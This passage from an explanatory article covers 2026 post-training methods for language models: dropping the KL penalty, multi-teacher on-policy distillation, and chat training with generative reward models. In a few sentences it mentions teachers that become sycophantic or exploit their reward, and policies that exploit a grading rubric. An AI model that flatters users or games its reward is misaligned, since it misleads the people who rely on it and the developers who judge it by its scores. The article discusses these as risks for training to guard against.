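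Moonshot's squared term behaves similarly. Suppose a token's log-probability rises by 0.1 nats in each of 100 rounds. Each round adds a penalty of 0.01 × τ, for a total of τ. If the term instead measured the change from the starting model, the last round's penalty alone would be 100 × τ, because the log-probability would have risen by 10 nats.

These methods therefore replace the KL penalty in keeping training stable, but not in protecting against a reward model's errors or a slow loss of variety. Developers can still measure the model's distance from its starting point without penalizing it. Lambert shows a run of about a million episodes on OLMo-2-7B with β = 0, in which the reward climbed while the logged KL rose and then fluctuated. He calls this a healthy curve and says that a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model. Developers who monitor the KL log during training can use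 it to decide when to stop and investigate.

### Distillation from specialist teachers

Another 2026 technique keeps a KL term but changes its target. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, developers train a shared SFT model, then use reinforcement learning to turn copies of it into specialists in areas such as maths, coding and conversation. Finally, they train one student to match them all. In his December 2026 lecture, Lambert credits MiMo-V2-Flash, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, with introducing the method and lists DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra among the models that followed. He also names the latest GPT models, for which OpenAI does not appear to have published a recipe.

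The student writes an answer to a prompt, and the specialist for that kind of prompt computes how probable it would have made each token. *Vibe Research*, a researcher's blog, explains that the resulting estimate of the KL serves as the advantage for each token:

advantage at token t = log( π_teacher(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.4, the advantage is +1.39 and training makes the token more likely. If the student gave it 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −2.30 and training makes it less likely. A check of the final answer gives one score for the whole attempt, while the teacher gives a score for every token, so the student can learn even from attempts that fail.

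Averaged over the student's answers, the log-ratio of a whole answer is −KL(student ‖ teacher). This has the same form as the RLHF penalty, with the teacher in place of the reference model. The connection is exact if one takes the RLHF objective at β = 1 and sets the reward to log( π_teacher / π_ref ):

E[ log( π_teacher / π_ref ) ] − KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = −KL( π ‖ π_teacher )

The reference model cancels out, so nothing holds the student near its starting point. Training still has a definite end, since the student has nothing more to gain once it matches its teacher. If the teacher has become sycophantic or has learned to exploit its own reward, a student that matches it copies the fault. The protection therefore depends on how developers trained the teachers. Lambert says they use older-style recipes for this, which may well include a penalty towards a reference model.

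Developers choose the teachers differently. According to the notes on *Multi Teacher On Policy Distillation (MOPD)*, Z.ai starts the student for GLM-5 from a model that has finished reinforcement learning, and uses checkpoints from the ends of its training stages as teachers. Each teacher guides the student on the prompts from that teacher's own reinforcement learning. The ordinary penalty measures drift only on the current task's prompts, so it can miss forgetting on earlier tasks. The KL term here covers those earlier tasks, but it doesn't protect abilities that none of the prompts exercise.

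MiMo-V2-Flash uses SFT models, specialists trained with reinforcement learning, and the student itself as teachers, and it adds an outcome reward to the distillation signal. If the student's copy that serves as a teacher is frozen at the student's starting point, the distillation term is an ordinary KL penalty on the prompts assigned to that teacher.

The final scores don't yet show a large advantage for distillation over simpler ways of combining skills. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) cites a comparison by Wu and colleagues of three methods that started from the same experts: merging their weights, reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks, and distillation. Average scores differed by at most 1.4 points, but scores on individual benchmarks differed by up to 8.6 points. The choice of method seems to affect which skills the model retains more than it affects overall performance.

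### Chat training without a fixed reference

Most of the evidence for dropping the penalty has little bearing on preference training. DAPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero, ProRL and TMax don't train chat on learned preferences. TMax starts from a Qwen model that its developer had already post-trained, so its conversational behavior comes from that earlier training. Lambert presents GLM-5's removal of the penalty as part of a shift in training for tool use, so it is unclear whether Z.ai also trained conversation without a penalty. Nemotron-Cascade 2 learns human preferences by distillation from a teacher trained with RLHF, so any reference penalty would have applied when NVIDIA trained that teacher.

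Kimi K2.5 is the clearest case of a deployed assistant whose chat training has no fixed anchor. For general-purpose tasks, Moonshot uses generative reward models, language models that grade answers on qualities such as helpfulness, relevance and level of detail. It trains on these grades with the same reinforcement learning algorithm it uses for verifiable rewards, which has the mask and the squared term but no frozen reference. *Kimi K2.5* lists a different safeguard against reward hacking, grading with several alternative rubrics suited to different kinds of task. A policy that exploits one rubric may then lose points on another, but the extra rubrics would not correct a bias that all the graders share, such as a bias toward long answers.

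For Kimi K3, Moonshot combined this approach with distillation. The study notes *Kimi K3*, by Diogenes / Oratis, describe SFT followed by training nine experts, each for one combination of domain and reasoning effort, and then distilling them into one model. Rots's *Kimi K3* (2026), an independent implementation of the same paper, includes a generative reward model that can act as an agent while grading. The final model's KL term pulls it towards experts that, by Lambert's account, were trained without a reference policy.
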